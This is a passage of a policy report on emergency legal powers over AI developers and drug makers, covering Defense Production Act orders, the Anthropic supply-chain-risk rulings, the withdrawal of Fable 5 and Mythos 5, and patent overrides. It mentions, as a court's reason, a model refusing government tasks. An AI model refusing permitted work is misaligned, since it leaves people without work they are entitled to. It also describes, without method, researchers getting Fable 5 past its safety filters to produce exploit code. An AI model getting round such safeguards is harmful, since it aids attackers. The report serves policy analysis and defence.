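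Anthropic could reply that its usage limits are part of the service and that it sells no version without them, so the government would be demanding a product that does not exist. It could also cite the regulation that lets a supplier refuse an order when the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government, but he agrees with another legal analyst, Charlie Bullock, that neither side has an easy case.

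Forced retraining would be harder to justify, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could argue that the Act covers it, since the Act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item. But the Supreme Court has been sceptical when the executive claims very broad powers under ambiguous laws, and it recently used that reasoning to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs.

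Rozenshtein compares such an order with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that fills gaps in court procedure, and a magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had not given the government that power. The DPA expressly allows some compulsion, so the government would start from a stronger position than the FBI did. Anthropic could also make a free-speech claim if courts treat training decisions as expression, but that question is unsettled.

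Both arguments remain predictions because the government did not issue a DPA order against Anthropic. Hegseth may not have needed one. Baker observes that companies sometimes do what officials want because they know a power exists. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, so Anthropic faced the threat alone.

A demand to relax biology safeguards would not fit clearly into either category. A developer can switch off its safety classifiers without retraining the model. If the developer already offered vetted scientists a version with fewer filters, a court would probably see that version as an existing product, and the health department would have a stronger case for demanding priority access. If the model itself had learned to refuse certain biology questions, the department might need the developer to retrain it, which could also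 take too long to help in an outbreak.

A developer with a generous trusted access programme might therefore be easier to order to supply a less restricted model than one that has never sold such a model. Access agreements could reduce the developer's worry about such orders by stating which versions the government may request in an emergency and which safeguards must remain.

#### The supply-chain-risk designations

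The government instead tried to exclude Anthropic. In February, President Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security. In March, the government formally declared it a supply chain risk under two laws, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The designations let the government stop contractors and subcontractors from using Anthropic's products in government work. Rozenshtein had already pointed out a tension between treating Anthropic as a security risk and issuing a DPA order, which would have treated the same technology as essential to national defence.

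Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one was invalid under its statute, section 3252 of the military procurement code. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking publicly about AI policy.

The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 25 September, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. Anthropic had argued that the law required evidence of malicious intent. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority disagreed and accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions". The judges thought the deciding factor was the company's ability to control what Claude would do.

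Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment. The majority still found the risk sufficient because Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates that changed its behaviour. The majority also cited times when the model had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems.

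Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company does not become a supply chain risk under this law by openly enforcing limits on its product, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading distinguishes a supplier that openly refuses certain work from one that might secretly sabotage a system. The majority's reading gives the Pentagon far more leverage over developers, because almost all of them build some restrictions into their models.

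On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

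Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings favourable to the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and the court had not yet decided whether to rehear this one.

Neither ruling decided whether the DPA could force Anthropic to supply Claude. The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but it does not exclude the company from the federal government as a whole. The panel delayed the ruling's effect, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that contractors still face legal risk while the challenge continues.

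That could complicate the response to a biological emergency. A research company might use Claude to help the health department design a test while also working on protective equipment for the Pentagon. The company would have to keep the two projects apart or use another model for the defence work. The health department should find out which of its contractors face this problem before an emergency, because switching models during one could delay the response by several days.

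### The Act's expiry and H.R. 7688

Title I remains in force only because Congress keeps extending it for short periods. Most of the Act's powers lapsed on 30 September 2025. In November, Congress restored them until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, and in December it moved the date to 30 September 2026. Section 2004 of the temporary funding law now extends them to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed that law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

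Existing rated contracts would survive a lapse, and companies would still be protected from lawsuits for complying with them. But agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add a rating to an existing contract. Haynes Boone thinks agencies could arguably still place new orders under a broad rated contract signed before the lapse. The health department could therefore prepare for another lapse by signing such contracts now with makers of tests and vaccine ingredients. During a lapse, the government would find it much harder to order work from an AI developer that had no such contract.

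The president can currently use the Title I priority power whenever he considers it necessary or appropriate for national defence. The reform bill H.R. 7688 would limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters, so either he or the health secretary would have to make a declaration first.

In an outbreak, this would add very little delay, because the health secretary can act quickly and alone. For a suspected plot with no patients, the president could declare a national emergency, but a public declaration might alert the suspect before investigators found the laboratory. Congress could solve this by letting the government use the power confidentially for a short period, as long as it notified selected members of Congress immediately and made a public declaration afterwards.

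The bill would also have made Hegseth's threat harder to carry out, because the president would first have had to identify a declared emergency that an order for Claude would address. This public check is useful but perhaps weak, since the president can declare a national emergency without asking Congress.

The version of the bill that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published in March would also set a one-year limit on controlling a material's general distribution in the civilian market. The president could extend the limit by up to 180 days, but would first have to report to Congress that the extension was essential. If a pandemic lasted two years, officials would need new legislation or voluntary arrangements to keep rationing an ingredient.

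A House committee approved H.R. 7688 in April by 41 votes to none, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress could instead pass another short extension. Holland & Knight's *Beyond The Midterms* (Legal 500, 2026) lists a temporary funding law running into January or March 2027 among the likely outcomes, with narrow extensions for other programmes. Democrats are due to take control of both chambers in January, so the new majority may have to decide how much of the reform to keep.

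### European and British powers

The European Union has no close equivalent of a compulsory rated order for medical products. Its Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which began to apply on 29 May 2026, lets the European Commission send companies priority-rated requests once EU governments have activated an emergency mode. These requests ask a company to put an order for crisis-relevant goods ahead of its other work.

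The company can decline the request. If it accepts, it must give the order priority and can be fined for deliberately failing to do so, but it is protected from claims that delayed customers might bring under the contract law of EU countries. The request is therefore much closer to a contract with legal protection than to an American rated order.

The Act excludes medicines, medical devices and other listed medical countermeasures, so the Commission could not use it to request a vaccine. The Act might help with ordinary goods that a response needed, such as packaging. Its requests cover goods, so they are poorly suited to computing time and AI models.

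A separate 2022 regulation covers medical products. After the Commission recognises a Union-wide public health emergency, national governments can activate measures including joint purchasing, emergency research funding and monitoring of supplies. The Commission can ask manufacturers about their stocks and capacity, but the regulation gives it no general power to make them accept an order. The Commission relies more on money and contracts, including its agreements to reserve vaccine factories.

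Individual countries can be more forceful. In March 2020, France requisitioned stocks of protective masks. If several countries did this at once, each might keep supplies that patients elsewhere needed more urgently. In 2021, the Union also restricted exports by requiring companies to get permission before sending COVID-19 vaccines to many countries outside it. Italy used those rules to block a shipment of about 250,000 AstraZeneca doses to Australia.

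Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers broader powers than either EU regulation, but only under strict conditions. An emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen, and it must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Ministers must also need new rules urgently because existing law would be too slow or might not work well enough.

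Emergency regulations can requisition property, with or without compensation, and do almost anything else an Act of Parliament could do. In principle, ministers could take a stock of vaccine ingredients or require a data centre in Britain to give responders computing time. They could also try to make a developer supply a model with fewer restrictions, but would have to show that this was proportionate and compatible with human rights law.

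The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The regulations cannot create an offence with a prison sentence of more than three months. Ministers did not use these powers during COVID-19 and relied on public health law and a new Act instead, so how a company would respond to a British order for supplies is untested.

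The American system is probably the fastest for an ordinary purchase, because a company already has rules to follow and may have only six hours to answer. British ministers could use broader powers, but would have to write the rules during the emergency. Britain would also struggle to enforce an order against a developer whose staff, computers and model files were all in the United States.

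## Ordering a company to withdraw an AI model

In other emergencies, a government needs a company to stop supplying something. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. Officials said their concern was cybersecurity, so the case is only an analogy for withdrawing a model after discovering that it has a dangerous biological capability.

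### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected.

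Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its filters. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reports. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

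Officials spent around 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*. Anthropic says that at 1 p.m. on 12 June, officials gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The models were still available when a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m.

Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He gave no reasons for the requirement, which applied until further notice, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

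US citizens and permanent residents could legally have kept using the models. But according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

#### What each side said

White House adviser David Sacks said that a partner trusted by both the administration and Anthropic had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order after Amodei refused. Sacks thought the flaw could help someone operate a cyber weapon. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials also suspected a Chinese-linked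 group had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the bypass as narrow. The company said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. It later reported that every model it tested, including several weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

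Both sides agree that Amodei considered the problem too limited to justify a withdrawal, but they disagree about how much warning he had. Officials described hours of talks, while a source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had not heard of any national security threat before the 90-minute demand.

Anthropic's tests are the most detailed public evidence on how serious the flaw was, and they suggest that attackers lost little when Fable 5 was removed. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered only the examples in Amazon's report, so they could not show what else a skilled attacker might have extracted with the same technique. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government did not publish technical evidence for its view.

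#### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and intensive talks followed. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June Lutnick let the company provide Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use it again. Fable 5 remained under the order, so the model with fewer safeguards returned first. That makes sense if officials worried mainly about who was using the models, because they could check a short list of organisations but not the public.

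Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company promised to give the government more early access to important new models and to report serious bypasses quickly. Lutnick ended the licence requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. When the partial release began, it was still unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

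### Is-informed letters and the legal dispute

Lutnick's order was an is-informed letter, a private notice telling a company that a particular export now needs a licence. The Commerce Department can send one without first publishing a rule or inviting public comment. It has used such letters mainly to restrict exports of computer chips and chipmaking equipment to China, including Nvidia's. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

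Lutnick cited two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about such users, but it knows of no precedent for using the second power against every foreign person.

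It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Someone who uses a hosted model sends a question to the developer's computers and gets an answer back. The model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on those computers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three things the government might call an export.

Export law fits a model's weights best, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. A control on weights could therefore cover foreign engineers at Anthropic, including some needed to fix the flaw, but not ordinary users.

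The rules might sometimes cover a model's answers as well, because they apply to information needed to develop or use controlled items. Instructions for a cyber weapon, for example, could qualify. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick restricted the models themselves rather than particular answers, and did not say which controlled items the answers might help someone make.

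The government's case is weakest when users only access a model remotely. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. According to the Harvard essay, this argument is unlikely to succeed because Commerce has previously said that potential access to a technology alone does not count as releasing it.

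No court settled the question. Legion, a legal software company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, saying the loss of Fable 5 threatened its survival. It dropped the case after the order ended (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

#### Notice and review

Anthropic got a phone call and a letter with no reasons for the order. It could apply for a licence, but Commerce normally has up to 90 days to decide under its rules. A company can usually appeal within the department, though the restriction stays in force unless officials suspend it. Congress has exempted export controls from much of the ordinary law on court review of agencies, so a company that sues mostly has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

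On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether his department had skipped the consultation and public notice that the law on interim controls requires. They also asked whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, whether other models had the same capability, and what it would take to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

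Another weakness of an export order in a biological emergency is that it would depend on nationality. If a developer could separate its American users from everyone else, an American plotter could lawfully keep using the model. Just Security notes that Commerce can send "is-informed" letters about activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. These would suit a biological threat better than the military intelligence rule, but they would also depend on nationality.

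### The EU's power to restrict a model

The European Union has a more explicit power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The office prefers to start with informal technical discussions, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. If these do not resolve its concerns, it can take three formal steps, which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out:

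1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If the information is insufficient, or an independent scientific panel warns of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model and request access to it, including its source code.
3. It can ask the developer to comply with the law, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk to the EU. The European Commission's *Article 93* requires only that a withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate", but the Commission would still find it hard to defend one in court without technical evidence. Before requesting any measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and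 close the case.

The Commission must give reasons and normally allow the developer at least ten working days to reply, though it can shorten this in an emergency. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. If the developer ignores a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This process gives a company far more protection than Anthropic had in June. But Article 93 sets no timetable for an emergency, and Christoph warns that the AI Office has too few staff for its responsibilities. The power also covers only the EU market, so a plotter outside the EU could keep using the model unless the developer chose to withdraw it everywhere.

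### When the dangerous capability is biological

Hersman expects a biological crisis to be more ambiguous than the June case. Cyberattacks are common, so officials can see fairly easily how a hacking ability might cause harm. Known biological attacks are rare, and much of the information about who might attempt one is secret.

Because biological work is slow, someone who has just discovered that a model gives dangerous advice might need months to use it. A delay of a few hours in withdrawing the model will therefore not always matter. But people who already have the advice will still have it after the withdrawal, so investigators also need to find out who received it.

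Officials have at least four options, which they can combine.

| Option | Speed | Harm prevented | Cost to hospitals and researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full withdrawal | Hours; under five in June | Ends new help from that model, but not from others | Highest, since unrelated work stops too |
| Block on biology | Hours if a broad filter is ready; weeks for a precise new one | Most new biological help, unless users get past the filter | Moderate; other work continues |
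| Identity checks | Quick for users already vetted; days or weeks for others | Keeps out many anonymous users, but few malicious insiders | Low for vetted staff; delay and loss of privacy for others |
| Closer monitoring | Hours | Only what reviewers catch in time | Lowest, apart from some loss of privacy |

Fully withdrawing a hosted model is the surest way to stop it from giving dangerous advice, but it would also interrupt unrelated services. According to Nolan, British MP Al Carns said that hospitals and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. At the time, the model passed almost every biology question to a weaker model, so they probably lost mostly help with other work, such as writing software. In an outbreak, a hospital might rely on a model to organise records or plan staffing, and losing it could harm patients.

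Blocking biology requests, as Fable 5 did at launch, avoids much of the disruption of withdrawing a model. But after Anthropic narrowed the filter in August, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and the company admitted that Fable 5 was not usable for professional biology research. This would hurt vaccine teams most. Developers could keep such a broad filter ready for emergencies and let vetted responders use a separate version of the model.

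A broad filter would not help much if the problem was that users could bypass it. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter stops 99% of attempts, and that each attempt has an independent chance of success. The probability that someone gets through at least once in 100 attempts is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63, or 63%

That person would also leave a record of blocked requests, and a reviewer could close the account long before the hundredth request. A filter combined with close monitoring is therefore much more effective than either alone.

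Identity checks take longer to introduce. OpenAI vets the institutions of applicants to its life-science programme and verifies the applicants' identities, according to its *Trusted Access for Life Sciences*. Checks on ordinary consumers can be intrusive. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that Anthropic may store a scan of an identity document, a photo or video, and measurements of the user's face. Such checks might have helped Anthropic keep Fable 5 available to Americans in June, but nationality is weak evidence of whether someone is planning a biological attack. The scientists in Anthropic's five biological cases might also have passed a check on their profession.

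Monitoring burdens legitimate users the least, but it works only if the developer has records. Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for Fable 5. If testers discovered a dangerous capability 60 days after release, the conversations from the first month might already have been deleted. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a September update that lets some business customers use the model with no retention until a system that stores data on the customer's side becomes available. On the first day, an agency should therefore ask both the developer and its business customers to preserve records.

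For a hosted model, the best first response would usually be to block biology requests broadly, preserve the usage records and search them for anyone who has already used the dangerous capability. Vetted researchers could regain access within days. Officials should order a full withdrawal if the block keeps failing, or if the developer cannot separate the dangerous capability from the rest of the model quickly enough.

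### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

All four options depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 on its servers, users lost access because they had no copy of their own. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using their copy and share it with other people, and the developer cannot switch off any of these copies.

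A government could ask the developer and download sites to remove the model's files, or order cloud companies not to run them. This would slow the model's spread and might keep it from less determined users, but it would not affect existing copies. US export law may offer little help because it exempts software that is already widely available to the public.

Open-weight models also make withdrawing a hosted model less useful. The models that reproduced the exploit code in Anthropic's tests included Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models. If a downloadable model gave the same biological advice as a hosted one, withdrawing the hosted model would inconvenience hospitals without stopping a capable attacker. The government would then do better to tell DNA suppliers which orders to examine more closely.

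### What a fair emergency order would contain

Anthropic complained that the government had acted without a clear, fair process set out in law, but it did not object to the idea of a government blocking a dangerous model. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing for risks including biological weapons (Hendrix, 2026, *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*).

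*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a new agency that would review an urgent claim within 72 hours and could then impose a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency got independent confirmation and issued a written finding within 30 days. The agency's remedies would range from a repair with extra monitoring to a full emergency order. CAISI could provide the technical staff, but it has only about 30 people, so it would need far more money.

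Seventy-two hours should be enough to check whether a reported bypass works and whether other models give the same advice, but it is too short to test in a laboratory whether the advice is correct, even where testing would be safe. The evidence threshold for a first, short order could therefore be that independent biosecurity experts reproduce the model's answers, judge that they would substantially help someone cause mass harm, and find no equivalent in models the public can already use. A longer or broader order should require stronger evidence.

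Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a draft scale that could help grade bypasses of a model's safeguards. The scale would score each bypass on how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The companies have an interest in a scale that rates most problems as minor, so the government should decide which scores justify a withdrawal order.

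The order's scope should depend on the danger, not the user's nationality. The order should name the model and the dangerous capability, use the narrowest measure likely to work, and let vetted hospitals and response teams keep the access they need. Lutnick's list of trusted partners is a useful precedent, but it took two weeks. Agencies could prepare a similar list for health emergencies in advance.

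A fixed expiry date on a withdrawal order would make officials re-examine the evidence, but it could also put a dangerous model back in use if a laboratory result arrived late. A judge could prevent this by granting short extensions when officials show why they need more time. The judge would need a security clearance and independent scientific advice, and would have to review the case confidentially. Cleared engineers at the developer must also see the evidence, because they need to reproduce the flaw to repair it. They could view it securely at Hersman's proposed fusion centre. The public should get a summary that leaves out dangerous details.

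The order should also set out how the developer can return the model to service. It could name the tests a repair must pass, the official who will judge the results and the deadline for a decision. Access could return in stages, first to vetted responders, then to the public with biology blocked, and finally without the emergency restrictions. Clear terms would also give companies less reason to hide problems. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, warned after the June order that AI developers might become less open with the government, which would be particularly harmful in biology, where a developer may be the first to notice the danger.

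## Patents, trade secrets and compensation

When the only maker of a drug cannot produce enough of it, a government may want other companies to copy it. The inventor usually holds a patent, a right to stop others from making, using or selling the invention, normally for 20 years. The United States, the European Union and Britain can all override a patent in an emergency, with payment to the owner. But overriding a patent does not give other companies the know-how to make the product.

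### What a second manufacturer needs

A patent has to explain an invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, but it does not have to describe every step of reliable mass production. An antibody factory also needs the living cells that make the antibody, purification methods, quality tests, and staff who can tell when a batch is going wrong. Emergent ruined millions of vaccine doses even though it had instructions from both developers.

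COVID-19 was a rough test of how much patents matter. In October 2020, Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 vaccine patents during the pandemic, but it did not publish its manufacturing process. By February 2022, Afrigen, a South African company backed by the World Health Organization, had made a laboratory-scale copy without Moderna's help. No manufacturer brought a copy to market during the emergency. By contrast, the Swiss manufacturer Lonza signed an agreement with Moderna in May 2020, learned the process from Moderna's staff, and was making the vaccine's active ingredient by early 2021.

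The comparison is imperfect because Lonza had far more money and experience than Afrigen, and Moderna's promise did not cover other companies' patents. But the comparison suggests that a government in a hurry needs the inventor's cooperation as well as the right to use its patents.

Much of the missing knowledge consists of trade secrets, valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Competitors may work it out for themselves, but a patent licence does not require the owner to reveal it.

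Data from clinical trials can be another obstacle. For a set period, regulators generally cannot use the original company's trial results to approve a copy. In the United States, that period is five years for most new chemical drugs and 12 years for biological products such as antibodies. Even a manufacturer with permission to use the patent might therefore have to run its own trials, unless regulators granted an emergency authorisation based on other evidence.

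The weights of a hosted AI model are more like a trade secret than a patented invention. A developer might patent a training method, but permission to use the method would not give anyone the finished weights. Recreating them could take months and a lot of computing power. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights, which are numbers that a training program produced.

### How the US government can use a patent

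Under section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code, the government can use any US patent without asking the owner. It does not need to declare an emergency or try to negotiate first. The owner can sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation", but cannot get an order to stop production.

The power also covers contractors, subcontractors and anyone else who uses the invention "for the Government" and with its authorisation or consent. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026) explains that the original 1910 law covered only use by the government itself, and that Congress extended it to contractors within months of a 1918 Supreme Court ruling. The Court had held that a patent owner could still sue a shipbuilder that was making destroyers for the navy. In the late 1950s and 1960s, federal agencies used the law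 to buy cheaper copies of patented medicines.

Courts treat government use of a patent much like the taking of other private property. They first decide whether the government has taken the patent and then calculate what it owes (Congressional Research Service, 1989). The government usually owes a reasonable royalty, which is the fee that a willing owner and a willing user would have agreed on.

An example with invented numbers shows why the choice of measure matters. Suppose a generic drug company makes 10 million courses of a treatment for the government at $20 each, and a court sets a 10% royalty:

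10 million × $20 × 0.10 = $20 million

The patent owner might say it would have sold the same courses for $100 each, at a cost of $15. Its lost profit would then be:

10 million × ($100 − $15) = $850 million

The owner will argue for an amount closer to the second figure. Under section 1498, courts have generally preferred royalties, and they cannot triple the award as they can in a private patent case. Independent inventors, non-profits and organisations with no more than 500 employees can also recover reasonable legal costs, according to *28 USC 1498*.

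Section 1498 lets the government start production at once and argue about the price later, which suits an emergency. But the bill may remain unknown for years, and the law doesn't give the government access to trade secrets or trial data.

### Bayer and Cipro in 2001

The best-known threat to use this power followed the anthrax attacks of autumn 2001, when contaminated letters infected 22 people in the United States, five of whom died. AI played no part, so the case is only an analogy, but it involved a biological attack and a drug with one legal supplier. Bayer's US patent on the antibiotic Cipro was due to expire in December 2003.

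Health officials had enough antibiotics to treat 2 million people for 60 days and wanted enough for 12 million. Some pharmacies ran low as worried people bought their own supplies. But officials recommended the full 60 days of treatment for only about 10,000 people, so the main shortage was the gap between the existing stockpile and the planned one.

In mid-October, Senator Charles Schumer urged the government to use section 1498 to buy generic versions. Canada then ordered a million tablets from a generic manufacturer despite Bayer's patent, though it backed down within days. The US health secretary, Tommy Thompson, at first said he had no authority to override the patent. On 23 October, he told Congress he would ask for that authority if Bayer did not lower its price.

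Bayer and the government announced a deal the next day. The government would buy 100 million tablets at 95 cents each, down from an earlier discounted price of $1.77. The saving was:

100 million × ($1.77 − $0.95) = $82 million

The government could also buy a second 100 million tablets at 85 cents each and a third 100 million at 75 cents. The first order would have treated about 830,000 people at two tablets a day for 60 days, so the rest of the stockpile would have to include other antibiotics.

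The timing suggests that Thompson's threat helped. Generic manufacturers were ready to supply the drug, and section 1498 already gave the government the power it needed, whatever Thompson had said. But Bayer had some reason to doubt that he would carry out the threat. The United States was resisting wider use of patent overrides by poorer countries, and a trade summit on the subject was weeks away. Overriding Bayer's patent would have weakened the American position.

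The size of the order probably also explains part of the discount. But the initial cut was 82 cents, and Bayer's later prices fell by only ten cents for each additional 100 million tablets. Volume is therefore unlikely to explain all of the initial cut, unless the government's earlier purchases had been very small.

The effect of public pressure is harder to separate from that of the threat because both built up within about ten days. Bayer did not want to appear to be profiting from an attack. It also faced competition from doxycycline, a cheap generic antibiotic that works against anthrax. Some public clinics were reportedly paying about 43 cents for Cipro under a federal discount programme, so the negotiated price was probably not the lowest Bayer could afford.

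The threat probably sped up the deal and lowered the price, but one negotiation is not enough to tell by how much. Conditions favoured the government because other companies already knew how to make the drug. A government would have much less leverage over the inventor of a new antibody that nobody else could produce.

### Who pays when a contractor uses another firm's invention

In the Cipro case, the government bargained with the patent owner. It bought a COVID-19 vaccine from Moderna, but other companies said the vaccine used their inventions. Arbutus Biopharma and its licensee Genevant Sciences hold patents on lipid nanoparticles, the tiny fat droplets that carry mRNA into cells. They sued Moderna for money in 2022 but did not seek an order to stop vaccine sales.

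The US Army had bought just over 500 million doses from Moderna for about $8.2 billion. According to the Department of Justice, the contract expressly authorised Moderna to use any US patent in performing the work. Moderna therefore argued that the patent owners could sue only the government over those doses.

Judge Joshua Wolson in Delaware agreed that the government had consented, but he ruled that most of the doses were not "for the Government". He read the phrase to mean that the intended recipient had to be the government itself, not the public it serves. The ruling protected Moderna for about 6 million doses given to federal employees, but not for the other 494 million.

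Crockett's *Court Distinguishes EcoFactor but Excludes Moderna Damages Expert’s Reasonable Royalty Opinions* (2026) reports that on 24 February 2026 the judge also excluded the Moderna expert's opinion on a reasonable royalty. Moderna settled a week later. It paid $950 million in July to end the patent disputes worldwide, and will owe another $1.3 billion if the appeals court rules that section 1498 does not protect it, according to Arbutus Biopharma's *Arbutus Reports Second Quarter 2026 Financial Results and Provides Corporate Update* (2026).

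The contingent payment comes to about $2.63 for each of the 494 million disputed doses, or 16% of the average price the Army paid. The parties negotiated this figure, so it is not a court's estimate of what the invention was worth. According to Bloomberg's *Moderna Vaccine Patent Deal Sets Up High-Stakes Immunity Appeal* (2026), they deliberately left the legal question open for appeal when they settled.

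#### The appeal

The Department of Justice supports Moderna, arguing that the government benefits when it vaccinates the public in a national emergency, even if private citizens receive the doses. It also finds the judge's reading odd, because section 1498 would have applied to every dose, whoever received it, if federal employees had made the vaccine in a government factory. Earlier courts had applied the law to satellites that Britain would own, because the programme served US defence.

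Seventeen former judges, officials and scholars support the patent owners in the International Center for Law & Economics' *Amicus of Former Judges, Former Officials, and Academic Scholars*. Their brief, signed by the patent scholar Adam Mossoff, relies on contract language that distinguishes doses for the US government from doses for the US population. The American Intellectual Property Law Association adds that the government's consent is not enough, because courts must separately decide whether the work was done for the government (AIPLA (2026)).

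The Justice Department's reading seems better suited to a public health programme, since almost every vaccine the government buys in an epidemic goes to the public. Under Judge Wolson's rule, contractors would lose most of their protection when the government most needs them to move quickly. But a rule that let officials decide for themselves what counts as government use would leave patent owners with little protection against a careless or overly generous contract.

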